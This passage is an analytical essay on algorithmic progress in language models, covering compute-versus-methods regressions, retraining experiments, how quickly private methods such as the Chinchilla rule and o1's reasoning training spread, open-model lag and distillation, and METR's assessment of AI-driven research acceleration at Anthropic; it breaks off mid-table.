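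Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of computation. The period effect for the last period, which measures shared progress, is 0.692, and β is 0.789. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much computation to match a typical model from the last period.

The effect for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last period. The regression therefore shows a large gain between the first two periods and none afterwards. Three periods are too few to establish either that progress stopped or that its rate was steady.

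Computation, date and developer are correlated, since the largest models tend to be recent and to come from a few companies. To divide the credit among them, the team used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory. It adds the three factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit when added.

Across all 809 models, computation explains 32% of the variation in performance, company effects explain about 14%, and shared progress explains about 7%. The other 47% is not attributed to any of these factors. Among the 122 models from major developers, computation explains 45% of the variation. In narrower samples, company effects explain up to 34%.

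Shared progress can be large and still explain little of this variation. Models at the 95th percentile of computation used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so computation could create far larger differences between models than shared progress could. If all the models in a sample came out on the same day, shared progress would explain none of the variation, however much methods had improved over the previous year.

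The company effects vary widely. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The same conversion gives about 62 for Nvidia, 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but the last three estimates are not statistically distinguishable from no advantage. OpenAI's standard error implies a range from about a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times as much. These companies' models are so large that a small error in β greatly changes the performance the regression predicts for them.

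The comparison group also probably benefits from some of the large companies' expertise, because many developers fine-tune a model that someone else trained. Only 211 base models underlie 770 of the leaderboard entries. A small developer that fine-tuned Meta's Llama, for example, would have benefited from Meta's methods.

Models from the same company can differ in efficiency almost as much as the companies do. After allowing for date and computation, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold. A secret that improves all of a company's models can't explain this, but specialised training or errors in the computation figures could. A valuable private method found halfway through the period would also add to the spread, because the regression gives each company only one fixed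 effect.

### The frontier in log-odds

The best model's score rose from 30.2% in the first period, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% in the last, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, from 10^23.9 to an estimated 10^27.6 operations. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to computation, and summarise the share at the frontier as 80% to 90%.

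Those percentages depend on the starting point. Llama 2 belongs to the first period, so its shared progress is zero by definition, even though it is a transformer with rotary encoding and gated activations. The regression treats all methods already common in 2023 as background, so it can measure only later changes, not how much the transformer paper contributed to the field.

The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret. The coefficient of 0.789 puts both kinds of growth on the same scale:

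| | Growth | log₁₀ of growth | Change in log-odds (× 0.789) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress | 7.5-fold | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Frontier computation | 5,000-fold | 3.70 | 2.92 |

Computation grew almost 670 times as much as efficiency, but it added only about four times as much to the log-odds (2.92 compared with 0.69). Llama 2's score of 30% corresponds to log-odds of −0.84. The efficiency gain alone would raise that score to about 46%, while the growth in computation alone would raise it to about 89%, which is higher than GPT-4.5's actual score. The company effect adds another 0.3, and a remainder of −1.3 brings the total down to the actual change of about 2.5.

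A remainder of that size is equivalent to dividing the computation by more than 40, which casts doubt on the data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, and the figure comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose numbers the team itself calls uncertain. If the estimate were ten times too high, computation would contribute 0.79 less and most of the negative remainder would disappear. GPT-4.5 may also have been unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

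The team therefore repeated the analysis without the models that relied on those estimates. The best remaining recent model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. Computation contributed 1.5 to the change in log-odds and shared progress contributed 0.7, so the ratio between them fell from four to about two.

Even that may be too high. The study's figure of 10^25.8 operations for DeepSeek-V3 matches a calculation using the 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens given in DeepSeek's report. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and training computation depends mainly on those. Using the smaller number gives about 10^24.5 operations. With the study's coefficients unchanged, computation would then contribute about 0.5, less than shared progress. That estimate is rough, because correcting the other mixture-of-experts models would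 change the coefficients too, but the claim that computation dominates looks much weaker for DeepSeek-V3 than for GPT-4.5.

The coefficient also depends on the sample. For the larger models from major developers, β falls to 0.467 and the last period effect rises to 0.799, which converts in the same way to a shared gain of about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. A 5,000-fold increase in computation would add 1.7, again about twice the contribution of shared progress. This sample has only 61 models, but it is closer to the frontier than the full set, which is mostly small open models.

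Better methods matter more for models trained with less computation. The computation needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and company effects and shared progress contributed about equally. The team compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the smaller version. The figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 operations, appears to cover only the distillation, so part of the 50-fold reduction is computation that Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

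### Retraining older designs

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers who train a model themselves know how much computation they used. Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, in which researchers replace one component at a time with an older alternative and measure how much more computation the model needs to reach the same error. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the savings from the newer versions were:

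- 1.17-fold for the gated activation SwiGLU;
- 1.44-fold for rotary position encoding;
- 1.67-fold for the optimiser AdamW, compared with simple gradient descent;
- 1.87-fold for normalising before each block instead of after it;
- less than 1.05-fold for the choice among common learning-rate schedules.

OpenAI's gpt-oss uses the gated activation, the rotary encoding and the earlier normalisation. But the savings from individual components don't simply multiply. With four components reverted at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, although the separate results implied 3.55 times. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the computation needed 7.9-fold at this scale, instead of the expected 21.7-fold. Testing components one at a time overstates the value of those that work well together.

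These gains are far below 22,000, so the team looked at whether some methods save more in larger models. It trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

to the results, the same kind of curve that Microsoft AI used in its tests. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the reducible error on the left side shrinks, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer that uses C. The transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in computation. An early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements to the transformer hardly changed how it scales.

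When the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data contributes a further factor of 3.7 over the rule it replaced, from a 2020 OpenAI paper. All the other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.6. The total reduction is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of it and the Chinchilla rule for 16%, or 88% together.

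The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also identifies as a weakness. Gundlach and colleagues report that the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger, with the curves still matching the measured results at 10^16 operations. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM, which has been studied far less at scale than the transformer. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain in all of these variations, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

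The result is still weak evidence that frontier laboratories depend on public ideas, because the experiments could test only public methods. The 88% is a share of the gains from published methods, so including private methods could only lower it. Private methods could account for some of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, but the team suggests that better data, improved tokenisers and errors in its own extrapolation could also account for it. The 22,000 figure is itself uncertain.

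The curves fitted to the scaling experiments imply that a 5,000-fold increase in computation removes about 55% of a transformer's reducible error, but only about 43% of an LSTM's. How much a company gains from computation therefore depends on ideas, and some of what Mertens and colleagues credit to computation in their regression is the result of a public idea, the transformer.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of published training recipes and public text collections on model performance. They chose one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a program to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han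 trained models using combinations of recipes and text collections, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Newer data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The savings in computation, however, overlap a good deal. Patel and Han estimate a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas fully independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold. This overlap matches what Gundlach and colleagues found for architectural components.

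An outsider with no private information could have achieved this 15-fold gain. It probably understates what public methods are worth to a frontier laboratory, because the largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and many innovations, such as FlashAttention and stable normalisation, help mainly by making larger runs possible. But the gains from better data might shrink at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest that a large model can absorb mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one.

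### How fast methods improve

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If methods improve faster, a regulatory limit on computing power that prevents a dangerous model today will become ineffective sooner.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They expressed a model's capability as k·ln(F) + b, where F is its training computation and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama generation, because Meta had trained each generation with one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),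 or about 6, each year.

Only three Llama families had enough data for separate estimates, and those estimates differ. The estimated rate is 4-fold a year for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain the difference.

The table compares this with other estimates. The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain spread over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

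| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Published methods, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | None for the yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress in non-reasoning models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | None for the yearly rate |
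| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The highest figure in the table is a personal judgement by Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 3-fold and the 6-fold estimates. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess could change from day to day. He also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher of about 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

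Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, and developers can train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, so estimates from benchmarks tend to be higher. Distillation raises them further if researchers ignore the computation used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled.

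The estimates also use different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of transformers can gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, so a company that builds larger models each year appears to be improving its methods even if it has found nothing new.

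Treating all developers as equally skilled can produce absurd estimates of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold saving came from one month of progress, compounding it over a year would give a saving of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. The two companies were probably just good at different things. Most estimates contain a milder version of this error because they have no term for the developer.

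The bias can go either way. If companies with the most data also have the best methods, a regression will attribute to data some of the gains that came from methods. But Parker Whitfill found in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that the estimated benefit of more data was much smaller than controlled experiments suggest. He calculates, as a first pass, that the rate of progress could be overstated by a factor of about nine. If that applied to the 2024 estimate, methods would double in efficiency every six years instead of every eight months. That seems too slow, since Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold a year with public materials alone, although better data raises scores on their test in a way that it might not on a test of text prediction.

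The company term in the regression by Mertens and colleagues removes only some of this bias. If a company saves its best methods for its largest models, the estimated effect of computation will still include some of the effect of those methods.

Nobody has settled how much of this progress comes from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of it, although he thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. His examples include DeepSeek's latent attention and the Muon optimiser, which their inventors published. If he is right, most of the progress comes from work on data, which laboratories rarely disclose.

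### Shared does not mean public

Mertens and colleagues' results fit badly with the interpretation that shared progress is the contribution of public ideas and the company effect is the contribution of private ones. Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest company effects, yet both released the trained parameters of the models in question and published papers on how they made them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclose much less, but their estimated advantages are smaller and too uncertain to tell from zero. Mertens and colleagues nonetheless encourage the interpretation a little by calling the company effect "secret sauce" and describing shared progress as openly disseminated.

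Microsoft's case shows how a public idea can produce a company effect. Its open models in those years were mainly the Phi series, small models trained largely on text that larger models had written. Microsoft described the approach in its papers but did not release all the text. A rival could copy the idea but would have to generate and select its own data, and the result might be worse. The company effect would include the data, Microsoft's skill in producing it and the strength of the models that wrote it.

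Private ideas can also appear as shared progress, for example when engineers take an unpublished technique to new employers. Distillation raises the period effect without spreading any ideas. If OpenAI finds a secret way to make its chatbot better at chemistry and other developers train on the chatbot's answers, their models get better at chemistry too. This appears in the regression as progress across the field, even though only OpenAI knows the method.

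A private advantage can also count toward different categories, depending on when a company finds it and whether others get it. A method that only Google had in 2023 and everyone had by late 2024 would add to both Google's company effect and shared progress. If Google found the method in 2024 and kept it private, much of its benefit would go into the remainder. The remainder is the largest category in the full sample, so it could include important private methods as well as a lot of noise.

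For GPT-4.5, leaving out the negative remainder, the contributions since Llama 2 were 2.9 from computation, 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from the company effect. The two smaller contributions make up about 26% of the total, but the regression can't distinguish whether they came from private ideas, public ideas or a mix of both.

Forecasters have to make an assumption about how widely efficiency gains spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assumes that these gains help everyone. It acknowledges that catching up would take longer if companies kept data and algorithms to themselves. In its model, small developers still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. It makes little difference to them whether that happens through papers, hiring or distillation, but university researchers who want to understand the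 methods need publication, because no other channel reliably makes them available.

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a more direct measure of how fast private advantages spread, but it does not show how they spread either.

### Models after March 2025

The regression covers a period when companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining larger. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the computation such models use while answering. When they included them, training computation accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

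In data from Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also found that capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, a few months before o1 appeared. That finding is tentative, because their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning methods improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would. Using the coefficient from Mertens and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds, more than all shared progress added from early 2023 to late 2024. The methods behind this gain were at least partly private until January 2025, when DeepSeek described how it had trained R1. The dataset ends shortly after that.

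Epoch AI also observes that models kept improving over the following year without much growth in training computation. If so, the figure of 80% to 90% for computation at the frontier describes GPT-4.5 and earlier models, not the models of 2026. The data also predate Anthropic's report that its own models were speeding up its research. Repeating the study for current models would require figures for how much computation companies use for reinforcement learning and for each answer, and companies publish very few of these figures.

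## How long private methods stay private

Outsiders can learn something about secret methods from model release dates. If a laboratory keeps a method secret and rivals match its model within a few months, either they learned the method quickly or they did not need it. This inference needs a baseline, because building a large model takes time even when a company knows exactly how. GPT-3 provides one, since OpenAI published most of the method along with the results.

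### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI's paper of May 2020 described GPT-3's architecture and training settings. OpenAI kept the training code and trained parameters private and sold access to the model online. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, examines how long other laboratories took to match or surpass GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, and Google had one, PaLM, after about 18 months. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and published the result, OPT-175B, after 23 months.

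Even 23 months may be too short, because Cottier later told a reader that he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication if he were starting the project again. He had counted a replication as successful if the new model had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

His best guesses at what the two projects required were:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
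|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computation including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost of copying GPT-3 fell mainly because chips improved, and published details helped less. Cottier estimates that disclosing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves an imitator about 8% of the computation, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. He thinks that if OpenAI had also released its training code, Meta would have finished its copy of GPT-3 about two weeks earlier, and EleutherAI, which had less money and fewer experienced engineers, would have saved about two months. EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3 reached only 20 billion parameters.

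These savings are small next to a delay of almost two years. The imitators mostly needed chips and people who could train a model across thousands of chips. OpenAI had not explained the software it used for this, and engineers at Nvidia spent time developing their own, according to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022). Meta then built on Nvidia's public code.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that a much larger language model would be worth the money. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

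Image generators spread faster. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion came close to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 within months. Cottier points out that Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation, and that newer chips made each unit of computation about six times cheaper. It was therefore roughly 36 times cheaper to train than the original GPT-3. How quickly a rival catches up can thus depend more on the price of training than on what the leader publishes.

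### The Chinchilla rule

DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule on 29 March 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Until then, laboratories had mostly followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and used extra computation to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and outperformed both GPT-3 and the much larger Gopher.

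DeepMind fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are fitted constants. With DeepMind's constants, GPT-3's error comes to about 2.00. The limited number of parameters contributes about 0.06 of this, and the limited amount of text about 0.25. By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would match GPT-3 using a third of the computation.

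Some of DeepMind's competitors may have known the rule before DeepMind published it, and its threefold saving would have given them a reason to keep it secret. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic did know, but he doesn't explain how he knows or how long they had known. *Is the scaling race finally on*, an essay written a week after DeepMind's paper, offers some circumstantial support. Its author had predicted a year earlier that models would grow enormously, but companies kept replicating GPT-3 and nobody published a model with vastly more parameters. Knowledge of the rule would explain why a company had stopped making its models larger, but a shortage of chips would explain it equally well.

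Even if Shlegeris is right, it is unclear how many times the rule was discovered. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some had worked on GPT-3, so they could have brought the idea, or the beginnings of it, with them. It is also unclear how long the rule stayed secret, because the date of the internal discovery is unknown.

Companies that relied on the open literature wasted money because they didn't know the rule. Meta finished training OPT-175B around the beginning of 2022 and made it the same size as GPT-3 because it was copying GPT-3. If OpenAI did know the rule by then, Meta was spending millions of dollars to reproduce a design that OpenAI already considered wasteful.

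In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues repeated DeepMind's fit of the formula above and found problems with its constants, so the figures of 0.06 and 0.25 are approximate. Their own fit agreed better with DeepMind's other methods, which supports the basic rule.

Explaining the disagreement with OpenAI's 2020 result also took further work. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced that result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced the difference to three causes: how OpenAI counted the computation in the model's last layer, how long it took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether it tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. Anyone running small experiments to plan a large model could make the same mistakes, even after reading the two conflicting papers.

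### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's work on reasoning models has the best-documented dates of any method that really was secret. The project, known in rumours as "Q*", existed by November 2023, according to Redwood Research. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, so it kept the capability to itself for at least ten months. DeepSeek released R1, with a description of its training, on 20 January 2025.

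When OpenAI released o1, it published test results and a chart showing that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. It did not publish the learning algorithm or the training tasks, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Imitators therefore knew which approach to pursue, but had to work out which problems to train on, how to score the answers and how to keep a long training run stable. DeepSeek had a head start because it already had its own learning algorithm, GRPO.

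Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25, although the o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, the best-equipped laboratories worked out the method much sooner than the release dates of rival models suggest.

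No other company is known to have matched o1 in the ten months before OpenAI announced it, but at least one did within about four months afterwards. The announcement seems to have helped competitors more than any leak of the method. The secret looks short-lived when measured from release, but it lasted at least 14 months from the start of the project, and OpenAI benefited from it throughout.

Companies may now have less time to benefit from a method before they reveal what it can do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris doubts that a leading company could still wait that long. He expects these delays to lengthen again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its competitors.

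### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models provide many more comparisons than these three cases. The usual way to measure their lag behind closed models is to choose a series of scores on a benchmark, often five percentage points apart. The lag at each score is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, R1 reached several scores 4.3 months after o1-preview did.

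In 2026, about 110 such comparisons on 17 benchmarks showed open models lagging by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In April 2026, Epoch AI used its own capabilities index and described the lag as roughly constant, although the gap in training computation had widened. Whether open models are falling further behind may therefore depend on which tests are used.

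The eight-to-ten-month figure is the age of the closed models that the best open models now match. It is not a forecast of when open models will match today's best closed model. It could also be somewhat too high, for two reasons. Evaluators test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score first by luck. Some evaluators also run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their test questions private, and these companies' software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse.

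### What a quick match can hide

Distillation is the most serious problem with using dates to infer how long methods stay private, because it lets a follower match a leader's scores without learning the leader's methods. Shlegeris cites the small gap between open and closed models as a reason to think companies have few important secrets, but he adds that open models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their developers may be further behind in methods than in scores.

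Distilling a model takes a modest amount of text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accuses it of using. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Very small models retain much less of R1's ability, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

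Distillation is a less convincing explanation for the older cases. DeepMind was building its own large model when GPT-3 came out, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so rivals could not simply copy the part they most needed. The recent lag of open models is harder to interpret, because distillation was common and easy by then.

Benchmark scores can also exaggerate how close open models are to closed ones. The lag is nearly twice as long on private questions as on public ones, which suggests that some developers of open models train on the public questions or on very similar ones. They may also train, to a lesser extent, on the kinds of task that appear in private tests. The lag on ordinary work could therefore be longer than ten months, but there is no comparable measurement. Still, open models are within a year of closed ones on private tests, which they could not achieve only by memorising public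 questions.

Knowing that something is possible also helps followers. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew from AlphaFold 2 that the problem was solvable, and within seven months they reached 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The o1 announcement probably had the same effect. Knowing in advance that a risky idea works is very valuable to a company deciding whether to spend a year on it.

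When competitors quickly match a method, it hasn't necessarily leaked. They may have rediscovered it through their own experiments while the original stayed private. The commercial result is much the same for the company that found it first, because selling a model shows competitors what the model can do.

### Why copying does not close the gap

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computation can catch up by using it more efficiently. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that an idea narrows such a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

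Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and equally good methods. If both adopt a technique that doubles efficiency, the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute. If the follower alone gains a factor of four from distillation, the leader's advantage shrinks to 2.5 times. Some techniques help the leader more, such as the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

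Copying seems to work in both directions. A leading laboratory can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read Google's, and it can usually pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A follower that learned a secret on the day a model was released might still need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so they are evidently not getting tested recipes for free.

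Distillation is the exception, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its strongest model for internal use or selected customers.

The argument is persuasive about catching up, but it may lead readers to underestimate the importance of copying. When a leader finds a new method, its advantage grows until the followers copy the method, which returns the gap to its previous size. A follower that could not copy would fall further behind with each discovery, so a constant lag may be a sign that ideas are spreading well.

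The gap in computation can also account for much of the lag in months. Suppose that methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, and that everyone's training computation grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, and a company with a tenth of the leader's computation is log 10 / log 24 of a year behind, or about nine months. That is close to the lag on private benchmarks, even though both companies have identical methods in this calculation. The calculation is rough, because the growth in computation is an assumption and real companies differ in many other ways, but it shows that a lag of eight to ten months can arise without any secret methods.

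### How the ideas spread

The methods behind GPT-3 spread mainly through published work. Before Meta's OPT-175B, companies produced nine models comparable to GPT-3 by making relatively small changes to existing methods. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which public tools, datasets and smaller models gradually make it easier to reproduce a model that remains closed. For instance, Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text that EleutherAI had collected for its own attempt to reproduce GPT-3.

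The role of departing staff is harder to establish. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and he told Cottier that the people behind Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. GPT-3 then gave the project "an organizational push". Irving did not say he had brought the idea with him, and Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper and the excitement after people posted demonstrations on Twitter.

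Released models helped smaller groups more than the leading laboratories, at least in the GPT-3 period. By the time anyone could download a comparable model, Google and DeepMind had built better ones. R1 was different because it appeared only months after o1 and came with a description of its training, so even a well-funded laboratory could learn something from it.

Independent discovery leaves the least evidence, because a company that works out a competitor's secret has no reason to announce it. Cottier thinks it played little part in the spread of GPT-3-like models, since OpenAI published first and others could read the paper. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another group would have made one of those discoveries about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and a senior member of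 the company later recalled that the wait was nerve-racking because a competitor could have published first.

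## What company records and outside inspections show

The best evidence on where a laboratory's ideas come from would be its own records of what it tried and what worked. Two disclosures in November 2026 gave outsiders a partial view of such records. Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examine its internal data, and OpenAI published the figures it uses to track pretraining. Both disclosures mainly cover how fast the companies' models are improving, with much less about whose ideas improved them.

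### METR's inspection of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in different kinds of training, historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's methods, internal surveys, and the company's attribution of progress to particular staff members. They also interviewed about 15 people.

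METR's access had limits. Anthropic declined a few requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

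That summary does not cover where ideas came from. A record that credits an improvement to an engineer does not show whether the engineer read about the method, brought it from a previous employer or invented it.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team agreed.

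The published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence that Anthropic sped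 up than that it doubled its pace.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

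As with OpenAI's o1, measuring a lead from public release would leave out the time these models spent inside the company. Anthropic finished training the first of the three models at least three months before METR's report came out, and in those months its staff could learn from a model that competitors could not test.

### Level and pace

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause models to start improving faster. Mertens and colleagues found that computation accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Both can be true, because a model's performance and the rate at which models improve can have different main causes.

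Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates growth in effective compute into growth in computation and growth in the efficiency of methods. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

g = g_C + g_M

Here g is the yearly growth in effective compute, g_C is the part from computation, and g_M is the part from methods. Suppose computation grows tenfold every year, which adds 1 unit a year, and methods add 0.25 units a year for four years and then 1.5 units in the fifth.

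| | Each of years 1–4 | Year 5 | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1 | 1 | 5 |
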